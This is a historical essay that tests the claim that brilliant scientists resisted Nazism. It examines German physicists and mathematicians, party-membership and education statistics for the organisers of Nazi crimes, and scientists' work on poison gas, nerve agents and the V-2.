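Aaronson's examples also don't match the historical record well. He names Heisenberg as one of the few first-rate exceptions, but Todorov writes in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* that Heisenberg never joined the party or any affiliated organisation. Heisenberg also stayed away from the Leipzig rally of November 1933. In 1934 Stark asked his fellow laureates to declare their support for Hitler, and Heisenberg, Planck, von Laue and Nernst refused. Lenard, Stark, Lorenz, Butenandt and Forssmann would have been better examples. Physicists as a group were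 not resistant to Nazism either. Todorov reports that 56 per cent of German nuclear physicists were in the party, slightly above Deichmann's figure for biologists.

### "German physics"

Lenard and Stark were gifted experimenters who came to hate the theoretical physics that had made Einstein famous. In the 1920s they launched a movement for "German" or "Aryan" physics. Its followers rejected relativity and the heavy use of mathematics as products of a Jewish way of thinking, and praised a supposedly German preference for ideas that people can picture and test. Deichmann (2020) notes in *Science and political ideology* that most of the movement's support came from young lecturers and Nazi students.

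Stark had backed Hitler before 1933 and expected a reward. According to Hoffmann and Walker's *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* (2004), the regime made him president of both the main research funding body and the national institute for physical standards. He also wanted control of the journals, university appointments and the German Physical Society. But he made enemies among powerful Nazis, and the society chose an industrial physicist as its president instead. He had lost the presidency of the funding body by 1936 and that of the institute by 1939.

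The movement could still hurt people. In 1937 the SS weekly *Das Schwarze Korps* attacked Heisenberg as a "White Jew", meaning a non-Jew who supposedly thought like a Jew. Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Ludwig Prandtl, Germany's leading expert on aerodynamics, also wrote to Himmler in Heisenberg's support. The SS investigated Heisenberg, and Himmler cleared him in 1938. But the Munich chair he had expected to inherit from his teacher Arnold Sommerfeld still went to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer with no standing in theoretical physics.

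In 1940 the party officially restored the reputation of theoretical physics. The movement had not even stamped out relativity. *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"* (2016) shows that a few people in Germany kept working on it. A similar attempt to found an "Aryan" biology also failed, according to H-Net.

This was a victory for good physics, but it is weak evidence that good physicists rejected Nazism. In his letter to Himmler, Prandtl conceded that some "non-Aryan" researchers were inferior and peddled "Talmud-wares". Carl Ramsauer, who became president of the Physical Society in 1940, sent the government a memorandum in 1942 in which he defended modern theory and called the struggle against "the Jew Einstein" justified. Perhaps both men wrote what they thought would work, but they asked the regime only to accept the physics, and they used its antisemitic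 language to do so. A physicist could also be a Nazi without believing in "German physics". The young party members who pressed the society to remove its last Jewish members in 1938 were not followers of Lenard and Stark.

Debye, then the society's president, gave in to them and to the ministry. He asked all German Jewish members to resign, citing "compelling circumstances", and signed the letter "Heil Hitler!" Hoffmann and Walker point out that the society held out longer than the chemists' or engineers' associations, partly because the regime cared less about it.

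The campaign supports one part of Aaronson's description, because Lenard and Stark deeply resented colleagues who had overtaken them. But they were not mediocrities, since each had won a Nobel Prize for work that physicists still respect.

### Planck and von Laue

Planck led the Kaiser Wilhelm Society when Hitler came to power, and he tried to protect Jewish scientists through private appeals. In 1933 he told Hitler in person that Jews could be good Germans, and he mentioned Fritz Haber, the chemist who had directed German gas warfare in the First World War. Hitler flew into such a rage that Planck could only leave. Planck stayed in office and performed the rituals that came with it, though a foreign visitor saw him hesitate repeatedly before giving the Hitler salute.

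Planck's boldest public act was to hold a memorial ceremony for Haber in 1935. Haber had resigned in April 1933 when the government required him to dismiss his Jewish staff, and he died in exile the next year. The Ministry of Education took the ceremony as a provocation and told professors to stay away. Most obeyed, though some sent their wives. Planck presided and Hahn spoke. Hoffmann and Walker call the event the high point of public dissent by scientists under Hitler. If they are right, even the strongest public dissent was very mild, since the organisers insisted that they intended no defiance.

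Von Laue went further. At a physics congress in Würzburg in September 1933, Stark planned to announce that his institute would direct all German physics. Von Laue spoke before him and described the Church's persecution of Galileo in a way that invited the audience to think of Einstein. He later blocked Stark's election to the Prussian Academy of Sciences. He is also said to have avoided the Hitler salute by always carrying something when he went out. The authorities did not discipline him for the speech or for blocking Stark's election.

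Even von Laue wanted Einstein to keep quiet, and warned him in 1933 that the government held almost all German scholars responsible "when you do something political". Von Laue and Planck believed that science should stay apart from politics. That belief gave them a reason to refuse Stark's declaration for Hitler, but also not to attack the regime.

Grüttner and Kinas consider a united stand unrealistic, but Heisenberg's biographer David Cassidy argues, as Todorov reports, that academics could have mobilised mass opposition in early 1933 if more non-Jews had followed the example of Einstein, Haber and the physicist James Franck. Cassidy's claim can't be tested, but von Laue's case is some evidence for it. Von Laue publicly obstructed a leading Nazi and kept his post, so other famous scientists probably had more room to resist than they used, though a lecturer waiting for a chair had much less.

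### Mathematicians, Jordan and Heidegger

Hoffmann and Walker describe Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, as an enthusiastic National Socialist. Jordan never won a Nobel Prize, but in January 1938 Heisenberg proposed him for the Physical Society's Planck Medal and wrote that Jordan had contributed as much to the theory as Max Born, who later won a Nobel Prize for it.

The mathematician Oswald Teichmüller is an even clearer case. He joined the Nazi Party as a student in 1931, and in November 1933 he led a student boycott that drove the Jewish mathematician Edmund Landau from his Göttingen lecture room. Within a few years he had founded a theory of curved surfaces that is now named after him. He died on the eastern front in 1943, aged 30. *Quasiconformal mappings, from Ptolemy's geography to the work of Teichmüller* (2017) collects conflicting memories of him. The mathematician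 Werner Fenchel recalled that Teichmüller handed out Nazi propaganda in the Mathematics Institute until an administrator threw him out. Hans Wittich, a colleague who never joined the party, thought Teichmüller could not have had much time for politics because he sat in the library all day, but the boycott shows that he was politically active in 1933.

Ludwig Bieberbach, a Berlin professor, posed one of the most famous problems in complex analysis in 1916. He publicly defended the boycott of Landau, argued that races have different styles of mathematics, and helped launch the journal *Deutsche Mathematik* to promote that view. It is hard to call Bieberbach a second-rate mathematician, and Teichmüller clearly was not one.

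Heidegger belongs here too, despite Aaronson's doubts about him as a philosopher. He joined the party in May 1933, shortly after becoming rector of Freiburg University, and remained a member until 1945. As rector he secretly reported the chemist Hermann Staudinger, a future Nobel laureate, to the authorities over his pacifism in the First World War.

These four men refute any strict rule that first-rate minds reject Nazism, though not a weaker tendency.

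### Who was free to choose

Much of the German scientific elite could not have joined the Nazi Party because they were Jewish. Suppose a country has 100 first-rank scientists and 100 second-rank ones, and the government bars 30 of the first group and 10 of the second as Jewish. If half of the eligible scientists in each group then join, the party gains 35 first-rank scientists and 45 second-rank ones, even though eligible scientists in both groups joined at the same rate.

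| | First rank | Second rank |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 100 | 100 |
| Barred as Jewish | 30 | 10 |
| Eligible to join | 70 | 90 |
| Joined | 35 | 45 |
| Share of all who joined | 35% | 45% |
| Share of the eligible who joined | 50% | 50% |

Eligible people in the two groups joined at the same rate. First-rank scientists joined less often overall, by ten percentage points, only because the racial law excluded more of them. An observer who counted everybody might mistakenly attribute the difference to their intelligence.

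The numbers are invented, but evidence suggests that the real imbalance was in the same direction. In *Die Vertreibung jüdischer Chemiker und die Forschungsforderung in der Chemie*, Deichmann (1995) counted how often other scientists cited 750 academic chemists between 1945 and 1954. Those who had emigrated received 2.4 times as many citations on average as those who had not, even though the average includes emigrants who never found scientific work again. Part of the gap may come from differences between fields. About 35 per cent of physical chemists emigrated, against 8 per cent of inorganic chemists, and scientists in some fields cite more than in others. Emigrants who worked in Britain or America were also closer to where much of the postwar literature was published.

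Most of the scientists the regime expelled did nothing that could be counted as a moral choice. Meyerhof, who had won the 1922 Nobel Prize in medicine, was trying to survive. He kept his institute until 1938 by failing to produce the proof of ancestry that the ministry demanded, and then fled. The zoologist Karl von Frisch, who won the prize in 1973, could not document one grandmother's descent. In 1941 officials tried to force him out of his Munich chair, but he kept it. His absence from the party doesn't show what his views were.

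Haber and Franck are different, because they resigned in protest even though exemptions in the civil service law would have let them stay for a time. Counting them as opponents would raise that group from 4 of 16 laureates to 6 of 18. That would improve the elite's record for moral courage, but it would not show how tempted elite scientists were to join the party, because the party would not have admitted either man.

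### Were party members worse scientists?

Aaronson's term "second-raters" could still be accurate for the people who were eligible. A direct test would compare the citations of party members with those of non-members of the same age and field. Deichmann's 1995 report uses citation counts only to compare emigrants with those who stayed, but it also examines which chemists received research money.

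Of the 619 chemists who stayed, about half applied to the main funding body at least once between 1933 and 1945. From 1940, 56.7 per cent of these applicants belonged to the Nazi Party. In most years, membership does not seem to have brought applicants much extra money. Members' share of the money was well above their share of the applicants in 1935 and 1938, but roughly matched it in most other years before 1942. From 1942 to 1945, members received about 5 per cent more.

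The pattern varied by field. In physical chemistry, Nazi party members did clearly better from 1938, largely because Peter Thiessen controlled the grants and ran an institute full of well-funded party members. In 1945 he awarded 71 per cent of the field's project money to his own research. But in organic and inorganic chemistry, party members received markedly less than their share.

This last result is the best hint in Aaronson's favour. Deichmann thinks the funders supported good research, and notes that they gave money to 11 of the 12 Nobel laureates in her study who stayed. Perutz reports that grants in biology also depended more on scientific quality than on ideology. If so, the organic and inorganic chemists who joined the party may have been somewhat weaker scientists than those who did not. But they may also have been younger or asked for less money, and a grant is only a rough measure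 of merit. If the difference is real, it also fits the simpler explanation that people with poorer prospects had more to gain from joining.

Some of the codings above may need revision, because two projects may produce better data. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, is building a database of its members' careers and their closeness to the regime, including party membership. In June 2026 the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), an annual gathering of laureates and young scientists, promised to commission research into the biographies of individual laureates who attended in its early years, after *Der Spiegel* asked about Hans von Euler-Chelpin, a German-born laureate who worked in Sweden.

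### The war as a test

Aaronson argues that the more moral side won the war partly because it attracted better minds. There is good evidence that Germany damaged its own science. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012), Waldinger compared university departments that lost scientists to the Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 per cent of its facilities lowered it by about 0.05. In a 1942 memorandum, Ramsauer warned that Germany had fallen behind America in physics, partly because of appointments made for reasons other than merit.

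The dismissals only partly explain America's lead. Von der Heyden and colleagues find that Germany dominated Nobel nominations until 1933 and the United States did afterwards. But they also describe advantages that American universities had been building since early in the century, such as greater autonomy and better-organised graduate training.

"Attracted" is also misleading. Most refugees went to Britain or America because Germany had thrown them out or was about to, and Enrico Fermi left Italy because its new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Many others on Aaronson's list, including Turing, Tutte, Feynman and Compton, were on the Allied side because they were born in Allied countries. The refugees' best-known work, the atomic bomb, was not ready until two months after Germany surrendered. Codebreaking and radar did help to defeat Hitler, but native British scientists did much of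 that work, alongside Poles and others.

The Soviet Union is the hardest case for the argument. Most German soldiers killed in the war died fighting the Soviets, who lost more than eight million soldiers themselves. American trucks and food helped a great deal, but the Allies probably could not have won in Europe by 1945 without the Red Army. Yet, as Deichmann observes, the Soviet state suppressed genetics for decades and persecuted and killed scientists who dissented, whereas Nazi ideology did not change the content of most basic research in Germany. Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant geneticist, starved to death in prison in January 1943.

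The Soviet Union also got first-rate work out of people it had imprisoned. The secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the war, in a prison design bureau. His skill helped the winning side, but the Soviet Union obtained it by coercion, not because its cause was moral.

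## How educated were the organisers of Nazi crimes?

Planning deportations or commanding a firing squad was rarer and took more commitment than joining the Nazi Party, which was common and often half-hearted. The people who did these things are therefore a harder test of the idea that intelligence restrains anyone. Soon after the war Eugen Kogon, who had survived the Buchenwald camp, portrayed SS men as brutal, poorly educated misfits who could not hold down normal jobs, according to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team's *The Evolution, Structure, & Membership of the RSHA*. His portrait resembles Aaronson's resentful second-raters and may fit some camp guards, but historians who later studied the leadership found a great many university graduates.

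### Eleven million party members

*Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* (Bosshart, Deter and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest study of who joined the Nazi Party. The researchers used an AI model to read 16.3 million images of membership cards covering about 11 million people. That total includes everyone who ever joined, so it exceeds the roughly eight million who were members at the end of the war. The model's readings matched hand transcriptions of 1,000 cards on 92 per cent of the entries.

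For each year, they compared new members with the population of the same county on eight traits: the shares working in farming, industry, trade and administration, and the shares of manual workers, self-employed people, Protestants and women. New members differed most from the population in the 1920s. The gap then shrank, apart from a small rise in 1933, and was smallest in the early 1940s.

Education was not one of the eight traits, so this result does not show how later members' education compared with their neighbours'. The team also rescaled the gap from one at its widest to zero at its narrowest, so zero marks the closest match, not a perfect one. Women still made up only 14.5 per cent of all members.

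The cards do record titles. About 0.9 per cent of members, or roughly 100,000 people, had a doctorate. This counts anyone with "Dr." on the card, including many physicians and lawyers who never did research. Bosshart and colleagues give no comparable figure for the whole population, so their study doesn't show whether people with doctorates were more or less likely to join than others.

SS members still differed from other party members. They were typically young men born between about 1905 and 1912, and were more likely to have a degree or doctorate and to work in law, medicine or a university. The great majority had no doctorate. Bosshart and colleagues don't give the exact share, but they plot it on a chart whose scale stops at 5 per cent. SS men also seem to have been more committed. Among those with a portrait on file, 39.4 per cent of SS men wore Nazi insignia in it, compared with 29.5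 per cent of party members.

Both differences are probably real, but they may be smaller than they look. The SS required education for its higher ranks, and the study probably over-represents officers, because many of its SS men come from an official gazette that recorded ranks and promotions. The paper also gives two sizes for this sample, over 46,000 in the text and 39,654 in a table. The difference in the portraits may partly reflect that SS men were more likely to own a uniform, whatever they believed.

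### The leaders of the security police

The Reich Security Main Office, founded in September 1939, combined the Gestapo (the secret political police), the criminal police and the SD (the SS intelligence service). It organised the deportation of Europe's Jews. It also directed the Einsatzgruppen, mobile units that followed the army into Poland and the Soviet Union and shot civilians, above all Jews. About 3,000 people worked at its Berlin headquarters, some 400 of them in senior posts.

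The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 of these leaders. Two-thirds had been to university, and about a third had a doctorate. *Knowing No Limits* (Arndt 2007), a review of Wildt's book, gives the share with doctorates as 50 per cent, which must mean half of those who had been to university. More than half of the graduates had studied law or political science, and 22 per cent had studied humanities subjects such as history or German literature. Only about a quarter of the leaders came from families with a university background, so most of the graduates were better educated than their parents.

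It is hard to find a leader of the office who did not also serve with a killing unit in the occupied territories, according to *Generation of the Unbound*, the Hamburg Institute for Social Research's summary of Wildt's project.

The best-known meeting of organisers of Nazi crimes took place on 20 January 1942, when 15 officials gathered in a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. In *The Participants*, Jasch and Kreutzmüller count ten who had been to university and eight who had doctorates. Eight had studied law.

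Six of the nine men who represented ministries, the party chancellery and the occupation government in Poland had doctorates, but only two of the six SS and police officers did. Reinhard Heydrich, who headed the Reich Security Main Office and called the meeting, had no degree. Neither did Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, or Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, who had not finished high school.

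Christian Ingrao's *Believe and Destroy* follows 80 SD officers chosen because they were graduates, so it cannot show how common graduates were, but it does bear on the officers' motives. Four-fifths of them entered the SD between 1934 and 1938, when its power and budget were growing, and about half had been active in the party before they joined the SS. Ingrao concludes that they acted more from fervour than from calculation. Mieszkowski (2013), in *The Banality of Intellect*, thinks the evidence only partly supports this, and that some may have gone along for the sake of their careers.

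Fear of punishment is a poor explanation for why these men took part. Most of the 80 served in the killing units, and Droumpouki (2014), in *Review of C. Ingrao's "Believe and Destroy"*, notes recent research showing that the SS did not punish members of these units who refused to shoot. Their education did not make them give up what they wanted, whether that was a racial utopia or a promotion.

In 1947 American prosecutors charged 24 members of the Einsatzgruppen, most of them commanders, and 22 stood trial, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The Harvard Law School Library's *NMT Case 9* records that the court convicted 20 of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the other two only of belonging to criminal organisations. In Military Tribunal II's *The Einsatzgruppen Case*, the judges remarked on how well educated the defendants were, counting among them eight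 lawyers, a university professor, a dentist, an art expert, an opera singer and a former clergyman.

These defendants were not a random sample of the killers. Earl explains in *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958* that the prosecutors wanted defendants to represent each of the worst Nazi organisations, and chose them according to the evidence investigators found. Ten of the defendants came from the Reich Security Main Office, so the trial largely confirms Wildt's picture but adds little independent evidence.

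| Group | People | How they came to be in the group | Been to university | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party members (Bosshart and colleagues) | About 11 million | Surviving membership cards | Not reported | 0.9% |
| Leaders of the Reich Security Main Office (Wildt) | 221 | Long service in senior posts | About two-thirds | About one-third |
| Wannsee participants (Jasch and Kreutzmüller) | 15 | Invitation from Heydrich | 10 (67%) | 8 (53%) |
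| SD officers (Ingrao) | 80 | Chosen because they were graduates | All | Not comparable |

### Why so many had doctorates

More than half the men at the Wannsee Conference had doctorates, compared with fewer than one in a hundred Nazi Party members. This difference does not show that advanced study made people into murderers.

If Wildt's one-third holds for all 400 or so senior posts in the Reich Security Main Office, people with doctorates held about 130 of them. The Nazi Party had about 100,000 members with doctorates, so roughly one in 750 of them held one of these posts, compared with about one in 40,000 members without a doctorate. Members with doctorates were therefore more than fifty times as likely to hold these posts, but a similar calculation for the leading officials of the patent office or the tax authorities would also give a large ratio. German ministries normally required a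 university degree for senior posts, usually in law. Jasch and Kreutzmüller add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today.

As with party membership, the organisers should be compared with other officials of the same age and rank. If a third of the section heads in the transport ministry also had doctorates, Wildt's figure would be evidence of how Germany recruited its officials, not of who was willing to kill. None of these studies makes that comparison. At the Wannsee meeting, the men from the civilian side had more doctorates than the policemen who ran the killing, but this is only a small hint because 15 people are too few to settle the question.

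Ambition may also have led men both to earn doctorates and to join the SS. A study of about 10,000 German soldiers, summarised in the Economic History Society's *Upward mobility of Nazi party members during the Third Reich*, found that members of Nazi organisations rose further in society than other men. This was because the movement attracted men who were already rising, not because it gave its members better jobs.

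The universities may still deserve some blame. Many of the leaders Wildt studied had been activists in the Nazi student association, which demanded the dismissal of Jewish and liberal professors, and three of the men at Wannsee had studied at Jena, a centre of nationalist thinking. Some students may well have left university more extreme than they arrived, but that would be because of the university's politics rather than the students' intelligence.

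The figures show that the organisers were not mostly ignorant failures. Even if education deterred some people, the regime still had enough graduates for this work. But this is evidence about educated people rather than brilliant ones, since a law doctorate requires far less ability than a Nobel Prize.

### Scientists inside the crimes

Some of the crimes needed experts as well as administrators. After the trial of the main Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, the first trial the Americans held there dealt with medical crimes. Twenty of the 23 defendants were doctors. The charges covered experiments on camp prisoners and the murder of psychiatric patients, which the regime called "euthanasia". The court convicted 16 defendants and sentenced seven of them to death.

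The German government had issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent for experiments on people, so these doctors could not plead that nobody had thought about the ethics of such research. One defendant, Gerhard Rose, was a leading specialist in tropical diseases at the Robert Koch Institute in Berlin. At a meeting of military doctors in 1943, he objected to experiments in which the SS infected prisoners at Buchenwald with typhus. Some months later he arranged a test of a new vaccine there by the same method, and prisoners died. Rose evidently knew that such experiments were wrong and once had the courage to say so, but this did not outweigh his wish to know whether the vaccine worked.

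Otmar von Verschuer, Butenandt's partner in racial research, was an elite scientist by this report's definition because he directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics from 1942. Josef Mengele, his former assistant in Frankfurt, held doctorates in anthropology and medicine. As a camp doctor at Auschwitz from 1943, Mengele selected new arrivals for the gas chambers and experimented on twins. He also sent the Berlin institute blood samples for Verschuer's protein research and the eyes of dead prisoners for a colleague's work on eye colour.

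In a 1944 report to his funder, Verschuer named Mengele as a collaborator and said that the blood samples came from people of different racial groups at Auschwitz. How much he knew about the killing is less certain, because his correspondence with Mengele has not survived. After the war a denazification tribunal fined him 600 marks, and in 1951 he became professor of human genetics at Münster. If he simply wanted the data and did not care how Mengele obtained them, his case comes close to supporting the possibility claim. But he also believed in Nazi racial policy, so scientific curiosity may not have been his main motive.

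Konrad Meyer, an agronomist and professor in Berlin, never needed to go near a victim to do his work. He ran the planning office of Himmler's agency for German settlement, where his staff of geographers, economists and landscape planners drew up versions of the General Plan East. The 1942 version proposed settling millions of Germans in Poland and the western Soviet Union over about 25 years, and estimated the labour and money required. The people who already lived there would have to work for the settlers, leave or die. Planning elsewhere in the SS went further. Mieszkowski, following Ingrao, describes a programme to displace more than 35 million people and exterminate another 21 million.

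The Americans tried Meyer alongside officials of the SS settlement agencies. The judges acquitted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity, convicted him only of belonging to the SS, and released him. He later held a chair at Hanover. Germany lost the war before it could carry out most of the plan, which helps to explain the verdict. The plan is still a clear example of intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, used for a monstrous end.

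Japanese army doctors also experimented on prisoners, so this use of medical skill was not peculiar to Germany.

### Intelligence tests at Nuremberg

Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist at the Nuremberg prison, gave IQ tests to 21 of the main Nazi defendants in 1945 and published the results in his *Nuremberg Diary*. Their scores ranged from 106, for the antisemitic publisher Julius Streicher, to 143, for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. Hermann Göring scored 138. The average was 128, higher than about 97 per cent of the general population.

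The scores are approximate. Gilbert used his own German adaptation of an American test, the Wechsler-Bellevue, and had to compare the results with American norms. He left out the sections on vocabulary and general knowledge because they depended too much on culture. The test also adjusts for age, which raised the scores of older men such as Schacht, who was 68. The men took the test as prisoners facing possible execution, although several of them seem to have enjoyed the chance to show off.

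None of this makes it likely that the group had only average ability. But, as with the doctorates, one would expect a high average among ministers, generals and bankers in any country. A fair comparison would need the scores of Allied ministers and generals, but nobody tested them.

A comparison within the group avoids that problem. The 11 men whom the court sentenced to death had an average IQ of 126, and the other ten averaged 131. The three it acquitted, Schacht, Franz von Papen and Hans Fritzsche, averaged 136. Aaronson would predict gaps in this direction, but with so few people they could easily be due to chance. A sentence also depended on a defendant's job and on which documents survived. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported most of the country's Jews, had the second-highest score, 141. Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who had a doctorate in law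 and succeeded Heydrich at the Reich Security Main Office, had the second-lowest, 113.

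## Why did leading scientists make chemical, biological and rocket weapons?

Most of the men who organised Nazi crimes were well educated, but few were brilliant. Inventing a new weapon takes scientific talent, so governments at war look for the best scientists they can find. Those who agreed to help included two Nobel laureates and the engineer whose later rocket took astronauts to the Moon. Famous cases like these can't be used to estimate how often leading scientists take on such work, but they show how much harm a gifted person could foresee, or even witness, and still go ahead.

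### The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three

In August 1914 the German army invaded neutral Belgium, where it killed more than 5,000 civilians and burned the university library at Louvain. On 4 October German newspapers printed an appeal "To the Civilized World", now known as *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three* (1914) after the number of artists and scholars who signed it. The signers denied that Germany had caused the war or that its soldiers had harmed any Belgian civilian except in the most desperate self-defence.

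The historian Roy MacLeod counts 12 signers who had won or would later win a Nobel Prize in science, including Max Planck, Wilhelm Röntgen, Paul Ehrlich, Walther Nernst, Fritz Haber and Philipp Lenard. Their signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because many signers agreed by telegram without seeing the text, and Planck publicly qualified his support in 1916. Even so, the signers vouched for an army's conduct in places they had not visited.

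The physiologist Georg Nicolai soon drafted a reply, the *Manifesto to the Europeans*, with Albert Einstein and the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, who had signed the first appeal. According to a note in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, they circulated it to many professors. The only other person willing to sign was Otto Buek, a philosophy graduate, and the text first appeared in print in 1917, when Nicolai included it in a book.

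National loyalty helps explain who signed which appeal. Einstein, a Swiss citizen who had moved to Berlin only that spring, had less loyalty to Germany to overcome. Intelligence does not explain the signatures, since Planck and Ehrlich were far more distinguished than Buek.

### Fritz Haber and poison gas

Haber had discovered how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which gave the world cheap fertiliser and gave Germany explosives when the British blockade cut off its imports. In an August 1914 letter, reprinted in Bunsen-Magazin (2019), he called defeating Germany's enemies "our ethical duty". When the armies became stuck in trenches, he proposed attacking with chlorine gas. He went to the front near Ypres in Belgium to help direct the first large attack, on 22 April 1915. It reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured 5,000 (Friedrich and James, 2017, *From Berlin-Dahlem to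 the Fronts of World War I*). *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* calls the attack a clear violation of the Hague agreements on the laws of war.

Nobody had ordered Haber to work on poison gas. Many senior officers considered it unchivalrous, so he had to persuade them to use it. His colleagues also had a choice. James Franck, Otto Hahn and Gustav Hertz, all future Nobel laureates, joined the gas troops. Max Born, another future laureate, refused every offer and worked on aircraft radios.

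Haber gave two main reasons for making gas weapons. In a 1920 speech to army officers, translated in the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, he said that gas was no more cruel than flying metal, killed a smaller share of its victims and did not mutilate them. He also argued that gas would save lives by ending the war sooner.

His first reason had some merit. Benedict Crowell, the American official in charge of munitions, reported that in armies that had masks, only 3 or 4 per cent of gas casualties died, and he too called gas humane. But the second reason was badly wrong. The British commander asked London for gas of his own within a day of the attack. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers on all sides without deciding the war.

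By 1917 Haber understood the danger of retaliation. He advised against using mustard gas unless Germany could win within a year, before the Allies could retaliate in kind. His objection was strategic, not moral. After the war he blamed the army's chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, for any breach of international law. Friedrich and James report that he never regretted his own part.

In *The Scientist as Expert*, Haber's biographer Szöllösi-Janze (2017) doubts that patriotism, the usual explanation, is enough to account for his conduct. Almost all German scientists thought the war was just, but few did nearly as much as he did. She thinks he cared more about power. In 1933 he recalled having been "one of the mightiest men in Germany". The problem itself also fascinated him, and he compared ordinary artillery warfare to draughts and gas warfare to chess. He left morality to the state, whose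 judgement he never questioned.

Her argument explains well why Haber did more than others, but nationalism still seems the best explanation of why so many followed him. Several of them later showed real courage. Heinrich Wieland, who worked on new poison gases at Haber's institute in 1917 and 1918, protected students with Jewish ancestry under Hitler. Franck resigned in protest in 1933, as did Haber himself. These men are unlikely to have lacked a conscience in 1915. They thought their country was in the right, which made the work seem a duty.

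The work did Haber's career little harm. The Allies put him on a list of alleged war criminals but later dropped his name. He received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his ammonia process, and nobody mentioned gas at the ceremony in 1920. By then he was helping to run a secret programme that continued gas research in breach of the peace treaty. Part of it used pest control as a cover, and scientists in the same network of institutes developed the insecticide Zyklon B, which the SS later used to murder people in the extermination camps. Haber died before this happened and had never imagined such a use.

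### The death of Clara Immerwahr

Haber's first wife, Clara Immerwahr, was also a chemist, and in 1900 she became the first woman to earn a doctorate at the University of Breslau. She took her own life on the night of 1 May 1915, after a party at their home to celebrate the gas attack at Ypres and her husband's promotion to captain. According to many popular accounts, including the University of Stuttgart's, she rejected chemical warfare as a "perversion of science". Writers often add that she was a pacifist and died in protest. If these accounts are right, she and Haber disagreed about chemical weapons even though both were chemists.

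The evidence for this story is thin. In *Clara Immerwahr*, Friedrich and Hoffmann (2017) trace the famous phrase to a 1967 book about Haber that gives no source. More than 40 years after Immerwahr's death, Franck said he thought the gas work had contributed to it, and a cousin recalled that she had told his wife about the gas's gruesome effects on animals. But in letters written within days of her death, Hahn's wife Edith and the physicist Lise Meitner both blamed an unhappy marriage. The headmaster of her son's school remembered her coming to tell him about the success at Ypres.

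Friedrich and Hoffmann also cite a letter she wrote early in 1915 to a Japanese chemist who had told her he opposed all war. She replied that she knew too little about foreign affairs to answer him properly. This letter is weaker evidence than the others because she wrote it under censorship and months before the attack. Her farewell letters are lost, according to Distillations' *Casualty of War* (2012). She may well have hated her husband's work, but nobody can show that she died because of it.

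### Richard Kuhn and the nerve agents

In the late 1930s chemists at the German company IG Farben discovered the first nerve agents while looking for pesticides. The army wanted to know how these poisons worked. Kuhn was well placed to find out because he directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg and had won a Nobel Prize for his work on vitamins and related compounds.

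The historian Florian Schmaltz writes in *Kuhn, Richard*, a biographical entry, that Kuhn opened a secret army laboratory in January 1941 in the rooms Otto Meyerhof had left when he fled. His team discovered how the agents act on the body and looked for antidotes. In 1944 he and a doctoral student also made a new agent stronger than the earlier ones.

Kuhn was closer to the victims than Haber had been. He and Karl Brandt, a leading organiser of the "euthanasia" murders, authorised money for gas experiments on prisoners in the Natzweiler concentration camp. At least four Roma or Sinti suffocated in the experiments. In 1943 Kuhn asked for help getting the brains of "young and healthy men". The brains would probably have come from people the regime had executed, but it is unclear whether he received any. In 1947 he defended the Natzweiler experiments as serving "a high aim for the whole of humanity".

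There is no sign that anyone forced Kuhn to do the work. The laboratory came out of long negotiations with the army, and he already had the prize, the institute and the presidency of the German Chemical Society. After the war he turned down two offers to do chemical weapons research in the United States, so he was able to refuse such work. When the Society of German Chemists stopped awarding its Kuhn medal in 2005, its board left open whether he had been a convinced Nazi or a careerist. He seems more likely to have been a careerist. He never joined the party, but he took one official post after another, and he reported an assistant to the Gestapo when the man's patent dealings threatened his own standing with the army and industry. Curiosity probably mattered too, since the army's question was an interesting problem for a biochemist.

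Many scientists besides Kuhn worked for the army. Schneider and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the directors of pharmacology institutes did research directly for it. Much of this work was defensive, but defensive research could also be criminal. *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* (Schmaltz, 2017) describes how SS doctors at Sachsenhausen wounded 31 prisoners with mustard gas in 1939 to compare treatments. Prisoners also had to work with too little protection in the Dyhernfurth factory, which made nerve agents that Germany never used in battle.

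### Wernher von Braun and Mittelbau-Dora

Von Braun had wanted to build spaceships since boyhood. In 1932, when he was 20, the German army offered to pay for his rocket research, and he accepted. Five years later he was technical director of the army's rocket centre at Peenemünde. There he led the development of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile.

Wernher von Braun joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and the SS in 1940, and by 1943 he held an SS rank equivalent to major. After the war he told the American army that the authorities had demanded he join the party, wrongly dating this to 1939, and that refusing would have meant giving up his life's work. He said he joined the SS on his military superior's advice. His biographer Michael Neufeld regards him as an opportunist with little interest in Nazi ideology. Von Braun's own account fits this view well, since he explained joining the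 party by his wish to continue his rocket work.

After British bombers struck Peenemünde in August 1943, the regime moved V-2 production into tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp dug out the tunnels, slept in them for months and assembled the missiles. About 60,000 people passed through the camp and its subcamps, and about 20,000 of them died. Not all of them worked on the V-2, but producing the missile probably killed more people than its attacks on London, Antwerp and other cities, which killed several thousand.

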